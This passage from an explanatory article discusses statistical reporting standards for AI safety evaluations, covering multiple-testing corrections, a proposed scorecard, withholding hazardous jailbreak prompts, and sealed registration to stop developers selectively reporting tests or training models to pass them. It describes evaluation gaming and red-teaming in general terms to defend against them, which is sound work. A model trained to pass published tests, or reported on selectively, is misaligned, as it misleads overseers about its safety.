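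His reporting of multiple testing is harder to check. He uses Holm for the three main comparisons and BH at 0.05 for differences within each model and benchmark. The figure with the BH results gives q but not the size of the family, and a separate file describes the test families. The BH family probably has 69 tests, since there are three scaffolds and 23 usable pairs of model and benchmark. Printing the family size next to q would save readers from having to work it out.

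### A scorecard without a total

Gringras proposes a standard Scaffold Safety Scorecard for developers' reports, with three parts:

- **Safety rates:** a matrix showing the share of safe answers for each benchmark and scaffold.
- **Number needed to harm:** the average number of cases per additional unsafe answer, compared with direct prompting.
- **Methodology stamp:** a record of whether the study was preregistered, whether graders were blinded, how well they agreed, and whether the results were recomputed under other analytic choices.

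He leaves out a composite index because he can't tell from his data whether an average of the four benchmarks ranks models reliably. This also makes sense for multiple testing, because readers can check a matrix class by class.

The number needed to harm is 1 divided by the difference between the two rates of safe answers. For map-reduce it is 1/0.073, or about 14. The figure is easy to understand but unstable when the difference is small. For ReAct it is 133, but the 95% interval for the difference, 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, gives a range of 83 to 500. If the interval includes zero, the number needed to harm has no upper limit. The figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since for map-reduce it is 5 for truthfulness and 12 for bias. A report should therefore give the figure for each benchmark, with an interval.

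The stamp doesn't cover the number of tests, the dropped tests or the correction method, even though comparing three scaffolds with direct prompting on four benchmarks takes 12 tests. Adding the six disclosures to the stamp would supply this information. Gringras writes that other researchers and AI developers have not yet adopted the scorecard.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Gringras's paper of October 1, which still cites the draft, neither that guide nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to test models in two answer formats or inside scaffolds. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but this doesn't specify an error rate or how to count tests.

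Unreported details of a test can change its results. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. According to Gringras's post, they traced the differences to how they extracted answers and to limits on answer length. Guidance that standardised these settings would make p-values from different testers more comparable, but readers still wouldn't know how many tests each tester had run.

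### Hazardous details and training to the test

Readers can check a report's statistics without seeing the prompts. An entry such as "severe hazard 3, 0 unsafe answers out of 149, limit 2%" is enough to compute a p-value. The report can therefore leave out prompts that attackers could reuse, such as one that succeeded in getting weapons advice. Even a list of confirmed flaws could show attackers where to look, so a developer may have good reason to withhold some entries until it has fixed the flaws.

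A confidential appendix can hold the prompts and the withheld entries. Developers already withhold material in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to an August 2026 risk report whose public version leaves out some passages. The public version of such a report should still give the total number of tests and mark each omitted result, so that readers can check the findings by setting the missing p-values to 0 and then to 1, as above.

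Developers could also train a model to pass published tests. Keeping the prompts secret or replacing them regularly reduces this risk. OpenAI used a separate attacker for half of its jailbreak prompts, but this is only a partial safeguard because OpenAI controlled both halves. An outside organisation that keeps the prompts and runs the tests itself offers stronger protection. OpenAI worked with one such organisation, Gray Swan, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection.

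### The cost of planning ahead

Preregistration can delay an evaluation, which matters if testers have only a few days with a new model. It adds little work for a suite that runs repeatedly, because evaluators can register the suite once and then file only the changes for each new model. The plan for the ten-test suite would fill the first few rows of the model report. Evaluators can also make urgent changes, as long as they log them with reasons, as Gringras did.

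Registering tests in advance is harder when a new model does something nobody expected. No plan could have included a test for that behaviour, and delaying the investigation to write a plan could be dangerous. The evaluator can report the behaviour immediately as an exploratory finding, then register a test and run it on new prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attack attempts in advance and tying results to an exact model version, both of which take little time.

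### Verifying a self-declared family

The hardest objection is that outsiders can't verify that a developer's declared family includes every test it ran. A developer could run 20 tests privately, then register only the ten with the best results. Even an accurate time stamp wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only when the developer filed the plan.

Sealed registration solves part of this problem without revealing the tests. Before testing, the developer publishes a hash of the plan, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It releases the plan with the results, and anyone can check that the plan matches the hash. Gringras used hashes to verify his blinding procedure, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' documents, publishes one for each version it stores. Neither is a sealed registration of a safety suite, but both show that the technique is simple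 to use.

Sealing a plan by publishing its hash has two weaknesses. If the plan is a selection from ten known tests, there are only 1,023 possibilities, so an outsider could hash each one and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. The developer could also seal all 1,023 selections and later reveal only the one that leaves out tests 1 and 2. To prevent that, the registry has to show how many plans the developer filed for each model.

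Sealing also can't reveal tests that a developer ran before filing. To expose those tests, an outside body would have to keep a standard list of hazards and require a result for each. Drug trials provide a precedent, but most of the negative antidepressant trials described earlier still went unpublished. A register therefore also needs a rule that every result be published.

An outside body could also rerun a random part of the suite. If a developer had falsified two of its ten results, rerunning three tests would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two, and rerunning five would have a 78% chance. Random variation between runs would make a falsified result harder to recognise, so the body would need enough fresh prompts for each test it repeats.
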